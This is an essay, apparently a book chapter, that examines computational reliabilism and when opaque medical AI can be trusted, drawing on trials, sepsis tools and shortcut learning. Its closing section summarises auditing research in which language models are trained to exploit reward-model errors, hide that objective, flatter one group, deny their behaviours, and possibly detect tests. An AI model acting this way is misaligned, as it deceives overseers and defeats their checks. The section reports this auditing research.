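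Durán finds indicators of all three types here. On the technical side, the system used best-first search, which follows the most promising link at each step and has a good record on graphs of this kind. The graph incorporated accepted biology, which gave the system a sound scientific basis. Physicians and chemists had also helped to develop the system.

Other scientists then scrutinised the proposal. Favalli and colleagues warned that blocking JAK1 and JAK2 would also weaken the body's defences against viruses, so some patients might develop shingles or herpes. Richardson's team agreed that caution was needed with those patients. Work on the drug continued, and Durán reports that further laboratory tests confirmed the team's view.

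For contrast, Durán imagines BenevolentAI*, a program that finds drugs by analysing data without any biology built in. He thinks that if it had proposed the same drug, researchers should not have believed the proposal until they had connected it to what they knew about the disease and tested the drug in clinical trials.

The example supports the theory less than Durán suggests. Baricitinib is only one success, and Durán doesn't say how many of BenevolentAI's other proposals were good, which one would want to know before calling the system reliable. Much of the evidence also concerns the drug rather than the system. Favalli's warning was based on knowledge of what baricitinib does in the body, and it would have applied equally if a chemist had proposed the drug.

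Durán admits that in the case of BenevolentAI* the reliability shifts to the people who interpret the output. This is partly true of the real system too. Scientists can debate a proposed drug for months, but a dermatologist doesn't have that much time for every ear she examines, so she needs a program whose outputs she can believe before anyone has checked each one.

BenevolentAI is also a poor example of doing without transparency. Durán himself uses its knowledge graph to illustrate transparency, because the graph let people see which proteins led the system to select baricitinib.

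### The face classifier

Durán's example of an unreliable system is Wu and Zhang's network for labelling faces "criminal" or "non-criminal". He describes its AUC of 0.954 as about 95% accuracy, but AUC measures how well the network ranks faces, not how often it labels them correctly. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.954 would correspond to an accuracy of about 88%, which is still high.

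The network passed other technical tests too. When Wu and Zhang changed its design and retrained every layer, it performed as well as before. They also considered whether lighting, camera angle or clothing might explain the result. They could claim validation and a kind of robustness under the 2018 list of indicators. However, all the versions seem to have learned from the same photographs.

Durán condemns the classifier for other reasons. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, but the network had only two labels and measurements of faces, with no connection to criminology, psychology or law. Durán calls such work "just a bunch of data analysis". He adds that researchers can manufacture high accuracy fairly easily through their choice of data and settings. He also notes that Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets well although it was wrong about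 how they move.

Durán is surely right that nobody should believe this network, but his definition of reliability may not support that conclusion. If a reliable system is one whose outputs are true most of the time, then a network that labels 88% of people correctly seems to be reliable, whether or not criminology supports it. Durán and Pozzi write that the network "can be deemed reliable" because of its accuracy, but that people cannot trust its outputs. In his own chapter, however, Durán uses the same network to show that accuracy is not enough for reliability.

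It seems better to resolve the conflict by treating the indicators as evidence of reliability than by making good scientific practice part of what "reliable" means. If it were part of the meaning, a program that was always right could be unreliable because of how people had made it, and little would be left of Goldman's idea. Nobody has a good theory of why the curve of a mouth should go with a criminal conviction, so there is little reason to expect the pattern to continue in new photographs. The two sets of pictures may have differed in some way that Wu and Zhang didn't think of, as the X-rays of patients with and without Covid-19 did. On this view, the network's record is good, but the missing science is a reason to doubt that its tendency to be right is equally good.

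A system whose outputs are "true most of the time" can also be wrong most of the times it gives a particular label. Suppose the network really is right about 88% of people with convictions and 88% of people without, and a town uses it on 10,000 residents, of whom 200 have convictions. It labels 176 of those 200 "criminal", but also 1,176 of the other 9,800. It is right about 8,800 people, or 88%. Yet only 13% of the 1,352 people it labels "criminal" have a conviction, so a judge who believed that label would usually be wrong.

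Goldman's theory has a similar difficulty, which philosophers call the generality problem. The same belief comes from many processes at once, some reliable and some not, and the theory doesn't specify which one to assess. For an algorithm, people can at least choose explicitly. They can ask how often a particular label is right for people like the one being labeled, rather than how often the system is right overall.

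### From good practice to a good program

Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises three problems for the theory. One concerns what he calls warrant transmission. The indicators are mostly facts about practices, such as testing and consulting experts, but the doctor wants to know whether the program itself is reliable. Good practices can still produce an unreliable program, so we need an explanation of how the merits of the practices carry over to the program.

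Durán writes that indicators either have a property that confers reliability or serve as a means of conferring it, but he declines to discuss how they do so. He says there is nothing "spooky" about it and offers his microscope example as a familiar case.

If indicators are evidence, a less mysterious answer is available. An indicator supports a program to the extent that reliable programs have it more often than unreliable ones:

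odds after = odds before × (share of reliable programs with the indicator ÷ share of unreliable programs with it)

Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all new skin classifiers are reliable, and that 80% of the reliable ones but only 40% of the unreliable ones pass a test at a second hospital. Because reliable classifiers pass twice as often, a pass doubles the odds that a classifier is reliable, from even to 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%. The testing practice doesn't have to transfer any quality to the classifier for this to work, because the test sorts reliable classifiers from unreliable ones, though imperfectly.

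This answer requires someone to know the percentages. Durán gives none for his indicators, and Durán and Formanek say they cannot measure how much each one contributes. A test at a second hospital is evidence almost by definition, but it is much harder to say how often a program turns out to be unreliable even though physicians helped design it.

The same arithmetic illustrates a weakness that Durán and Pozzi themselves point out, which they call "the tyranny of the few". People seldom have all the relevant indicators, so the few they do have may dominate the verdict. Suppose two favourable indicators are available and each doubles the odds. If they are independent, the odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. Now suppose there are four more that nobody has checked, each of which would have halved the odds. With all six, the odds would be 1 to 4, or 20%.

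Durán and Pozzi recommend collecting as many indicators as possible, and of many kinds, but they leave open how many are enough. The number may matter less than why some are missing. A missing test result is little evidence about the program if nobody has had time to run the test, but it is evidence against the program's reliability if the developer ran the test and kept the result quiet.

### What is inside the program

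Alvarado also doubts that anyone can judge an artefact's reliability without considering its internal features. Durán's own indicators suggest that Alvarado is right. They include the choice of a network's architecture, the treatment of kludges in the code, the settings used in training, and formal verification. These are all facts about a program's internals or how it was made, and somebody has to examine these to know them.

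Even the meaning of a word can be such a fact. Durán points out that once programmers have coded a concept like "health", the program applies it to everyone the same way. They might define a healthy person as one whose measurements fall within the normal range. But a community that considers blood transfusions harmful would regard a member who has had one as unhealthy, whatever the measurements. Someone who knows only the program's error rate can't tell which definition its makers used to count the errors.

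Durán can reply that knowing how people designed a program is different from following its computation. An engineer may know how many layers the skin network has, which photographs it learned from and what its labels mean, without knowing why it classified this ear as a melanoma. She has some of what Creel calls structural transparency, but the network remains opaque to her in Humphreys's sense. Computational reliabilism therefore doesn't require anyone to follow the five billion steps, but it does require that some people, not necessarily the doctor, know how the program is put together.

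### Opaque errors

Alvarado's remaining challenge is that errors may be opaque as well. Durán accepts that reliable systems sometimes fail, and he says that a system that keeps failing will no longer count as reliable. (Humphreys has objected that some errors are too serious to excuse even if they are rare, and Durán replies to him in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025).) But a doctor who knows that the network missed a melanoma, and doesn't know why, can't tell whether her next patient's case resembles the one it missed.

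Two networks that each make ten mistakes on 100 photographs are both right 90% of the time, but their mistakes may be distributed differently. If one makes its mistakes at random and the other makes all ten on the 20 photographs taken with phones, a doctor with a phone photograph should trust the second network no more than a coin toss. Alvarado therefore wants some idea "of the sources and the nature of possible errors", a phrase that *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) quotes with approval.

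A reliabilist can partly answer this objection. Testers can find this pattern from outside by counting errors separately for each kind of photograph, as long as they suspect that phones might matter. A record of successes and failures is little help in finding patterns that nobody suspects.

### Reliable for whom?

Schmidt and Blatt accept the basic idea of computational reliabilism but think it attaches reliability to the wrong thing. Goldman's theory is about processes that produce beliefs, and a program's output is not yet anyone's belief. A person has to interpret the output and decide what to believe, so the process that should be reliable includes that person.

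KIARA is a project to develop a robot that can explore dangerous places for the police, such as a suspected bomb laboratory. The robot's screen may show "door, 100%". An inexperienced user is likely to conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The same output may therefore lead to an unreliable belief in the first user and a reliable one in the second.

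The robot also draws a radiation map, which is designed for radiation from solid objects and may mislead people where the contamination is not solid. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the police use the map in 100 rooms. In 80 of them the only sources are solid objects, and the map is right in 78. In the other 20 it is right in only 4. An officer who always believes the map forms 82 true beliefs and 18 false ones. A trained officer believes it only in the 80 rooms where all the sources are solid and reserves judgement in the rest, so 78 of her 80 beliefs, or 97.5%, are true.

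Durán seems to have moved in this direction. In a January 2025 draft of his chapter, he defined a reliable "algorithm", but in the published version he defines a reliable "algorithmic system" and includes its social and technical setting. Schmidt and Blatt noticed a similar remark in another of his papers but complain that he doesn't draw out the consequences. One consequence is that a published error rate for the skin network does not establish how reliable a doctor's beliefs will be when she uses it. In the experiments on explanations, people often accepted wrong outputs and rejected right ones, and some were better than others at telling the two apart.

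Reliability can depend on the place as well as the person. Durán considers Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for cancer care, a success in the United States, though reporters found that IBM had exaggerated many of its claims. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of the system's outputs came close to the local doctors' best judgement. Durán concludes that a system may be reliable only locally.

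The program's own accuracy still matters, because training wouldn't help an officer whose map was wrong at random. Schmidt and Blatt agree that the reliability of the person's beliefs depends largely on that accuracy, and that there are good ways to measure it.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

Schmidt and Blatt also object that the theory sets no threshold. A process that is right 51% of the time produces more true beliefs than false ones, but hardly anyone would call it reliable. They argue that the threshold should rise with the moral stakes.

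They draw on a well-known example from the theory of knowledge. On a Friday, a woman who wants to deposit a cheque sees a long queue at the bank. She remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays, so she drives home. If little depends on when she deposits the cheque, most people would say she knows that the bank will be open. If a delay would be disastrous, many would say she doesn't know until she has checked the opening hours, although her evidence is the same. Philosophers call this effect pragmatic encroachment, and they disagree about whether it is real.

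People who deny it can say that the stakes affect what the woman should do, not what she knows. Durán and Jongsma similarly argue that reliability can justify a doctor in believing an output without justifying her in acting on it. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in premature babies. Doctors who agree about the risk can still disagree about which response is safer. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

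Who is right makes little difference to the doctor with the skin network. Suppose she considers a missed melanoma 100 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and let q be the chance that a lesion labelled "harmless" is a melanoma. Sending the patient home has an expected harm of 100q, and ordering a biopsy has an expected harm of 1 − q. She should send the patient home only if q is less than 1/101, so the label "harmless" has to be right more than 99% of the time. If a missed melanoma were only five times as bad, just over 83% would be enough. Being "true most of the time" doesn't guarantee that the label meets her threshold, whether she calls it a threshold for belief or for action.

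### Who can give the reasons?

Unlike Goldman's theory, computational reliabilism requires people to give reasons to think that a process is reliable. Schmidt and Blatt point out that most people can't provide them. The police officer didn't build the robot, and hundreds of developers may have contributed to its software. She can't assess their work, and she may not know how to choose an expert who can.

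They conclude that society needs certifiers, institutions that test systems against recognised standards and that other experts keep under scrutiny. Durán and Formanek also count expert knowledge as an indicator of reliability, but they mainly mean the knowledge of the people who make a simulation. Certifiers would judge other people's work, including whether users understand its limits. Most users would then be justified in relying on the certifiers' word. Schmidt and Blatt restrict this to liberal democracies, where people are free to expose a certifier's misconduct.

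A certifier can't assess a system entirely from outside either. Schmidt and Blatt say the certifier needs a "construction model", which lists the main design choices, the parts of the system and how they interact, the problems the developers expect, and what they have done about them. This provides more than a record of successes and failures, though far less than the ability to follow the computation.

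### Transparency as an indicator

In 2021, Durán and Jongsma readmitted transparency as an additional indicator of reliability, and even called it necessary. In his later chapter, Durán presents transparency and computational reliabilism as opposed kinds of justification, with transparency internal to the algorithm and reliabilism external to it, and he doesn't include explanation methods among his indicators. Schmidt and Blatt think reliability can replace a full explanation in some cases where the explanation would be too hard to get and the system is very useful. But they suspect that in many sensitive cases an explanation may be morally required however reliable the system is.

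If indicators count as evidence, explanations can in principle count too. Suppose engineers train many skin networks, some with planted faults, and apply the same explanation method to all of them. The heat map concentrates on the lesion for 90% of the sound networks and 30% of the faulty ones. A map that concentrates on the lesion would then triple the odds that a new network of the same kind is sound, which is a larger increase than the test at a second hospital gave in the earlier example. Without such an experiment, the map might still be accurate, but no one would know how much weight to give it.

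This use of an explanation avoids Durán's charge of circularity because the doctor treats the map as a sign of what kind of network she has, just as she might treat its results at another hospital. She does not argue that the lesion must be a melanoma because the network's own functions led to that answer.

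## When are good test results not enough?

Sometimes good test results are enough. The best example so far is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening with an AI program that nobody can follow step by step. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's main results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

### A black box that passed

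In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). The trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard screening, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The AI program, Transpara, is a convolutional neural network, like the skin classifier. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the program sorted the mammograms by risk. Two radiologists read the high-risk ones and one read the rest, with some support from the program.

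A woman with a false all-clear finds out only when her cancer appears. The researchers therefore followed the women and counted interval cancers, which screening had missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The researchers had decided beforehand to consider AI-supported screening no worse if its rate was at most 20% higher. It was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening therefore met the standard, although the apparent improvement could be due to chance.

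Screening with AI also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The false alarm rate was the same in both groups. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found a smaller difference in detection that narrowly missed statistical significance, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review.

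These rates amount to about 75 extra cancers found but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found within two years otherwise. Some may be dangerous cancers caught early, and others may never have harmed the patient. The position paper favours early detection as the explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, but a longer follow-up would be better evidence.

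Even so, the trial gives a Swedish clinic good reason to use the program without anyone having to explain its risk scores. It also tested the program and the radiologists together, as Schmidt and Blatt think a reliabilist should. The results may not hold in other countries, which have different radiologists, equipment and patients. England has now started a larger trial at 30 sites, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

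### A record that did not carry over

In 2018, the American company Epic Systems released a program to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The program used a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as the perceptron does. The main reason outsiders couldn't follow it was that it was proprietary, not that it was too complex.

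In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays. It gave a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without sepsis only 63% of the time (an AUC of 0.63), substantially worse than Epic had reported. It raised alerts for 6,971 stays, only about 12% of which involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

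One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that they and Epic disagreed about what sepsis is and when it begins, and that Epic had not miscalculated. Epic had used billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors or patients.

A later study of 77,000 patients found another problem. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the program may have relied partly on tests and treatments that doctors order once they already suspect sepsis. A program that uses such information, such as a prescription for antibiotics, can predict sepsis quite accurately without telling the doctor anything new. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*, the AUC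 was 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, no better than guessing, when they counted only those from before the first signs of treatment.

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which uses many small decision trees and can be adjusted by each hospital with its own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, and it still did reasonably well when they counted only predictions made before doctors seemed to suspect sepsis. But when they set it to catch 60% of cases, only 13 to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score needed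 for an alert at that setting was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia, so a patient with a score of 20 would have triggered an alert in Michigan but not at Emory.

The new version is clearly better, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one in August 2025. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found that several of Epic's prediction tools did worse in outside tests than in the company's own. According to the journalist Anuja Vaidya, Epic replied that most of those tests were of its first-generation models.

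### Reliable over which cases?

The sepsis program had three different AUCs in one hospital, depending on which predictions the researchers counted. A success rate is always calculated over some set of cases, and someone has to choose that set. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

Computational reliabilism bases belief in an output on the reliability of the system, so it must specify the set of inputs on which to measure that reliability. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, argues that the set can't include every possible input. Most possible arrangements of pixels are meaningless static, which a program that recognises animals will usually label as some animal. Limiting the set to realistic pictures does not help enough. Buijsman cites an experiment in which a network recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified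 them in 97% of possible poses. It labelled an overturned school bus a snowplough. If all these poses counted, nobody could justifiably believe the network about an ordinary bus on an ordinary road.

One could try to solve the problem by describing the process more narrowly, for example as "believing the network about upright vehicles". Buijsman objects that this doesn't fit the usual accounts of how people form beliefs, because a user who knows only that the program returned "bus" has the same evidence whether the bus is upright or upside down. He proposes instead to measure reliability over a range of cases limited by the content of the belief and by similarity to the actual input. If a doctor photographs an ear with a phone and the program labels it "harmless", the relevant figure would be how often "harmless" is right for similar photographs.

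This is better than an overall success rate, but someone still has to decide which photographs are similar. People would naturally compare the lesions, but a network that has learned to recognise rulers responds to those instead. Buijsman himself mentions that changing a single pixel can dramatically alter a network's answer. Two photographs that look the same to the doctor may therefore differ in ways that affect the output.

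Test results also depend on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) compared the second version's scores with three standard definitions. Among the same 198,494 hospital visits, 5,832 involved sepsis under one definition and 2,366 under another. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on the definition. Each figure is correct for its definition, so a hospital that chose the program for its 0.94 should check that its doctors care about the definition behind that figure.

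### The closed factory

Even a well-chosen set of cases can go out of date. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that diagnoses how severe a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, and when one of them has an unclear scan, the algorithm rightly diagnoses a serious cancer. Five years later, the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm still uses the old pattern. As a result, some patients have surgery for tumours that would never have harmed them.

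Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 patients from the area have unclear scans while the factory is open, and another 100 do after it closes. The algorithm labels all 200 cases "serious", but it is right about 70 in the first group and only 20 in the second. If surgeons operate on everyone in both groups, the hospital's records may look much the same, because nobody can observe how the tumours would have developed without treatment.

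Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials, and not Durán and Jongsma's indicators, can reveal such overtreatment. Comparing patients randomly assigned to different care would be the most direct test. But "only" seems too strong, because a hospital that noticed the factory's closure would already have a reason to doubt the old pattern. A trial can also go out of date. Excellent results from a trial completed while the factory was open would have given false reassurance after it closed.

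This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the cases people tested a system on and the cases it handles in use. Shifts can also be sudden. Buijsman describes how programs that predicted product demand failed when the pandemic began and people bought far more face masks and hand gel. Fraud detectors that treated sudden purchases of garden equipment as suspicious also failed.

Using a system can also change the cases people use to judge it. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt those orders, and it would then count as a correct prediction. The researchers found no significant change in the sepsis rate after the new version came into use, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

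Recent language models might also behave differently in ordinary use than in tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' 2026 work on models' internal activity suggests that these models can sometimes tell when a prompt is a test.

### The rule of three

Even if the test cases are exactly the right ones and the system passes all of them, its true failure rate may still be above zero. A short calculation shows how high it could be.

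Let p be the failure rate and n the number of independent cases. The chance that all n go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. We want the largest p for which a perfect record would still have at least a 5% chance, so we set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

According to the rule of three in statistics, if n cases produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

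| Cases without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 53,043 (MASAI's AI group) | 1 in about 17,700 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 cases without a failure. A single failure raises the number needed to about 474,000. Even a system that fails on average once in 200,000 cases, half the rate being ruled out, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 without a failure.

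The third row applies this to a large trial. Even if some strange kind of failure never occurred in MASAI's AI group, it could still happen to up to one woman in 17,700. Norway's programme screens about 250,000 women a year, so the failure might affect up to 14 of them.

Some errors can occur only in certain cases. A program can miss a cancer only in a woman who has one, so a test of whether it misses fewer than 1% of cancers needs at least 300 women with cancer. In MASAI's AI group, about 8 women in 1,000 had a cancer that screening found or that appeared later. At that rate, researchers would have to screen about 38,000 women to find 300 with cancer.

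The test cases must also be independent. A hundred photographs of one mole are not a hundred independent cases, because a classifier that gets one wrong will probably get many of the others wrong too.

The rule also means that Buijsman's proposal requires many test cases. The more closely the cases must resemble the doctor's patient, the fewer there will be. If the skin network labelled 20 very similar lesions "harmless" and was right every time, its failure rate for such lesions could still be as high as 14%. If it was right about 300 lesions that were less similar, the limit would be 1%, but the doctor would have less reason to apply it to her patient. More testing can provide more similar cases, though there may never be enough for unusual patients.

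### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys, whose definition of opacity most of this debate uses, thinks that reliability can't depend only on how often a system is right. In a 2020 talk that Durán discusses, he considered errors so rare that they hardly affect a system's success rate but so serious that people should no longer call the system reliable. For example, a face-recognition program might almost always identify the right suspect but then place an innocent person at the scene of a crime.

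Durán's example is the first Ariane 5 rocket. Its engineers reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. The new rocket's horizontal velocity was too large for the software to store as a 16-bit number, which can't exceed 32,767. The rocket went off course and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. One failure barely changed the software's long record of success, but it would have been absurd to install the same software in the next Ariane 5.

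Durán accepts that the objection is serious. His defence depends on why an error occurred. If it was random, like a one-off hardware fault, he thinks people have had bad luck and can still consider the system reliable. To find out whether it was random, they should run the system again under similar conditions. If it makes the same grave error, the cause is almost certainly systematic.

For systematic errors, he recommends different responses to different faults in the evidence for reliability:

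- If conditions have changed, as when people began to wear masks in front of face-recognition cameras, users should suspend their belief in the program until the old conditions return or engineers adapt it.
- If the evidence was of the wrong kind, they should replace it with better evidence. The accuracy of the "criminal" face classifier, for example, was no substitute for a theory of crime.
- If something was missing from the evidence, the experts concerned should debate the doubtful output. NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of drug misuse, flagged a woman named Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Checking her medical history would have revealed the mistake.

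These are sensible responses to a grave error, but most come too late for whoever suffers the first one. The test for random errors will also seldom help with a trained classifier. If nobody changes its weights, it normally gives the same answer to the same photograph, so nearly all its mistakes will repeat. Durán admits that his conditions probably don't cover every case, and suspects Humphreys is asking for more certainty than any theory can offer.

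Part of the disagreement is about whether reliability is meant to justify believing a system's outputs or using the system at all. Suppose one output in 100 is a minor error and one in 100,000 is a grave error a thousand times as bad. The grave errors barely change the system's accuracy, which is about 99%, but they account for half of the expected harm. A hospital could therefore reasonably refuse to use the system even if its doctors reasonably believe most of the outputs.

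But a grave error can also be evidence about the other outputs. If a colleague confuses a melanoma with an unusual mole, we may trust her as much as before, but if she diagnoses a melanoma in a photograph of a teapot, we wonder how she reached her earlier diagnoses. Suppose that a classifier would make a mistake like the second once in a million cases if it responded to lesions, and once in a thousand if it responded to something irrelevant. A single such mistake makes the odds that it responds to something irrelevant 1,000 times higher, even if its success rate has hardly changed. Humphreys is therefore right that the quality of errors matters as well as their number, though it doesn't follow that every grave error should invalidate a claim to reliability.

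### Can we test AI like a drug?

Doctors could rely on aspirin without understanding how it worked, so perhaps they can rely on opaque programs too. The philosopher Alex John London made an influential argument of this kind in 2019. Ratti and Zuchowski's *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* explains that he sees the same problems in medicine and AI. Researchers often know that a drug is associated with recovery without having a theory of why or knowing the mechanism, and they get around this with randomised trials.

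MASAI shows that much of the method carries over from drugs to algorithms. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, including in ways nobody has thought of, so a difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce is probably due to what is being tested, whether that is a pill or a neural network.

Ratti and Zuchowski nevertheless doubt that these similarities show that trials must work for AI. Even for drugs, they argue, we know that trials work despite the lack of theory only because experience has shown it. They think the comparison can suggest research strategies but doesn't prove that those strategies will succeed.

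The comparison with aspirin is weakest when an algorithm changes after it has been tested. Véliz and colleagues point out that aspirin's mechanism is constant, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. A company that altered the aspirin molecule would have a new drug to test, but software companies update their programs regularly. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, and when its main results appeared in January 2026, version 2.1 had been available to clinics for more than a year.

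In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the old and new versions on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms from 2009 to 2018. The new version was better overall, with an AUC of 0.928 instead of 0.908. It gave the top risk score of 10 to 689 of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 642. The old version gave the top score to 90 of the 200 interval cancers and the new version to 89, but these were not all the same women.

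| Score in version 1.7, then 2.1 | Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Lower, then top | 58 | 23 |
| Top both times | 631 | 66 |
| Lower both times | 37 | 87 |
| Top, then lower | 11 | 24 |
| Total | 737 | 200 |

Under MASAI's rule, two radiologists read any mammogram that gets the top score. The 24 women with cancer in the last column whose scores fell after the update would have had one reader instead of two. Another 23 would have gained a second reader. The new version also gave the top score to 31% of the women whom radiologists had recalled needlessly, up from 25%. The update is probably an improvement, but MASAI did not test it.

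The second version of the sepsis program is even less like a drug. Each of the four health systems had adjusted it with its own data, so Wong and colleagues in effect tested four slightly different programs. A fifth hospital would have yet another version. They therefore advise hospitals to test the program locally before relying on it.

Software has one advantage over drugs, because researchers can run a new program on mammograms from ten years ago and compare its scores with what later happened to those patients. Larsen and colleagues did this without putting any woman at risk. Such a comparison can show which scores an update changes, but not how radiologists will respond to the new scores or whether today's mammograms resemble the old ones.

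## What does a view inside add to testing?

Tests show how a program performs on the cases that people try. A program can pass them by using a pattern that would make it dangerous in practice, and reading part of the program may be the quickest way to find that pattern. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe the best-known example, from a 1990s project on pneumonia, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

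### The asthma rule

Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. On one set of records, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers also trained a less accurate program that produced readable rules. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients.

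This was true in the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than average. But if hospitals had used the rule to decide whom to send home, asthmatic patients would have lost the care that had lowered their death rate.

The researchers concluded that the neural network had learned the same pattern from the same records. They knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received prompt treatment, for example, it might have learned to send them home too. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

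Doctors' knowledge of asthma treatment confirmed that the rule was dangerous. People only inferred that the neural network followed it, though a tester could have checked by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in a few hundred records and comparing the predictions. That check doesn't require looking inside the network, but the readable rule gave people a reason to ask about asthma.

Testing the network on more patients would not have revealed the fault. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A program that predicts 5% will be right in every hospital that sends them to intensive care, and correcting it would make its test results worse. In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana said such a model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. A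 clinical trial might have exposed the fault, but only by sending asthmatic patients home.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Testing revealed a problem with the Covid-19 networks that relied on markers in chest X-rays before inspection did. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) took their positive images from a collection of 408 gathered from publications and websites, and their negative images from a single American hospital. When tested on X-rays from Spain, the networks lost half their performance.

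That result could have had several causes. DeGrave and colleagues tried simpler networks and tried counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of Covid-19 in it, but the loss remained. The heat maps and the marker swap then showed that the networks were using the markers. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of an image raised the predicted odds of Covid-19, so the networks were also responding to the patient's position.

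Inspection also cast doubt on the performance that remained. Patients with and without Covid-19 were positioned differently in both collections, so a network that relied on position could do fairly well in Spain too. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from either source. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the performance came from signs of disease. That conclusion is less certain than the result about markers, since a network that can recognise a patient's sex doesn't necessarily use it to diagnose Covid-19. But a test at a new hospital can clearly miss a shortcut that also works there.

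Researchers can look for shortcuts in a collection of images without inspecting any diagnostic network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness. If one of these networks can tell the positive X-rays from the negative ones, a diagnostic network could learn to use the same shortcut. The method found differences in sharpness and contrast in a public collection from computer scientists, but not in three collections put together by medical professionals. But it finds only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of, whereas a heat map may highlight one that nobody suspected.

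*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* identifies shortcuts as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically usable programs. It also warns that adding more data does not necessarily help.

### Auditing models with planted faults

A language model may have a fault that appears only in certain conversations. To test how well auditors detect such faults, researchers plant one and ask people who don't know what it is to look for it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, including answers that exploited those models' errors. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained.

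*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages and read the replies.

This suggests that access helps, but the evidence is weak. If one of the four teams was going to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a one in four chance that it would be the restricted team. The successful teams could also search the training data, which shows what the developers taught the model rather than how it computes an answer.

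*AuditBench* is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of training the models not to confess. One behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Instead of human teams, an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

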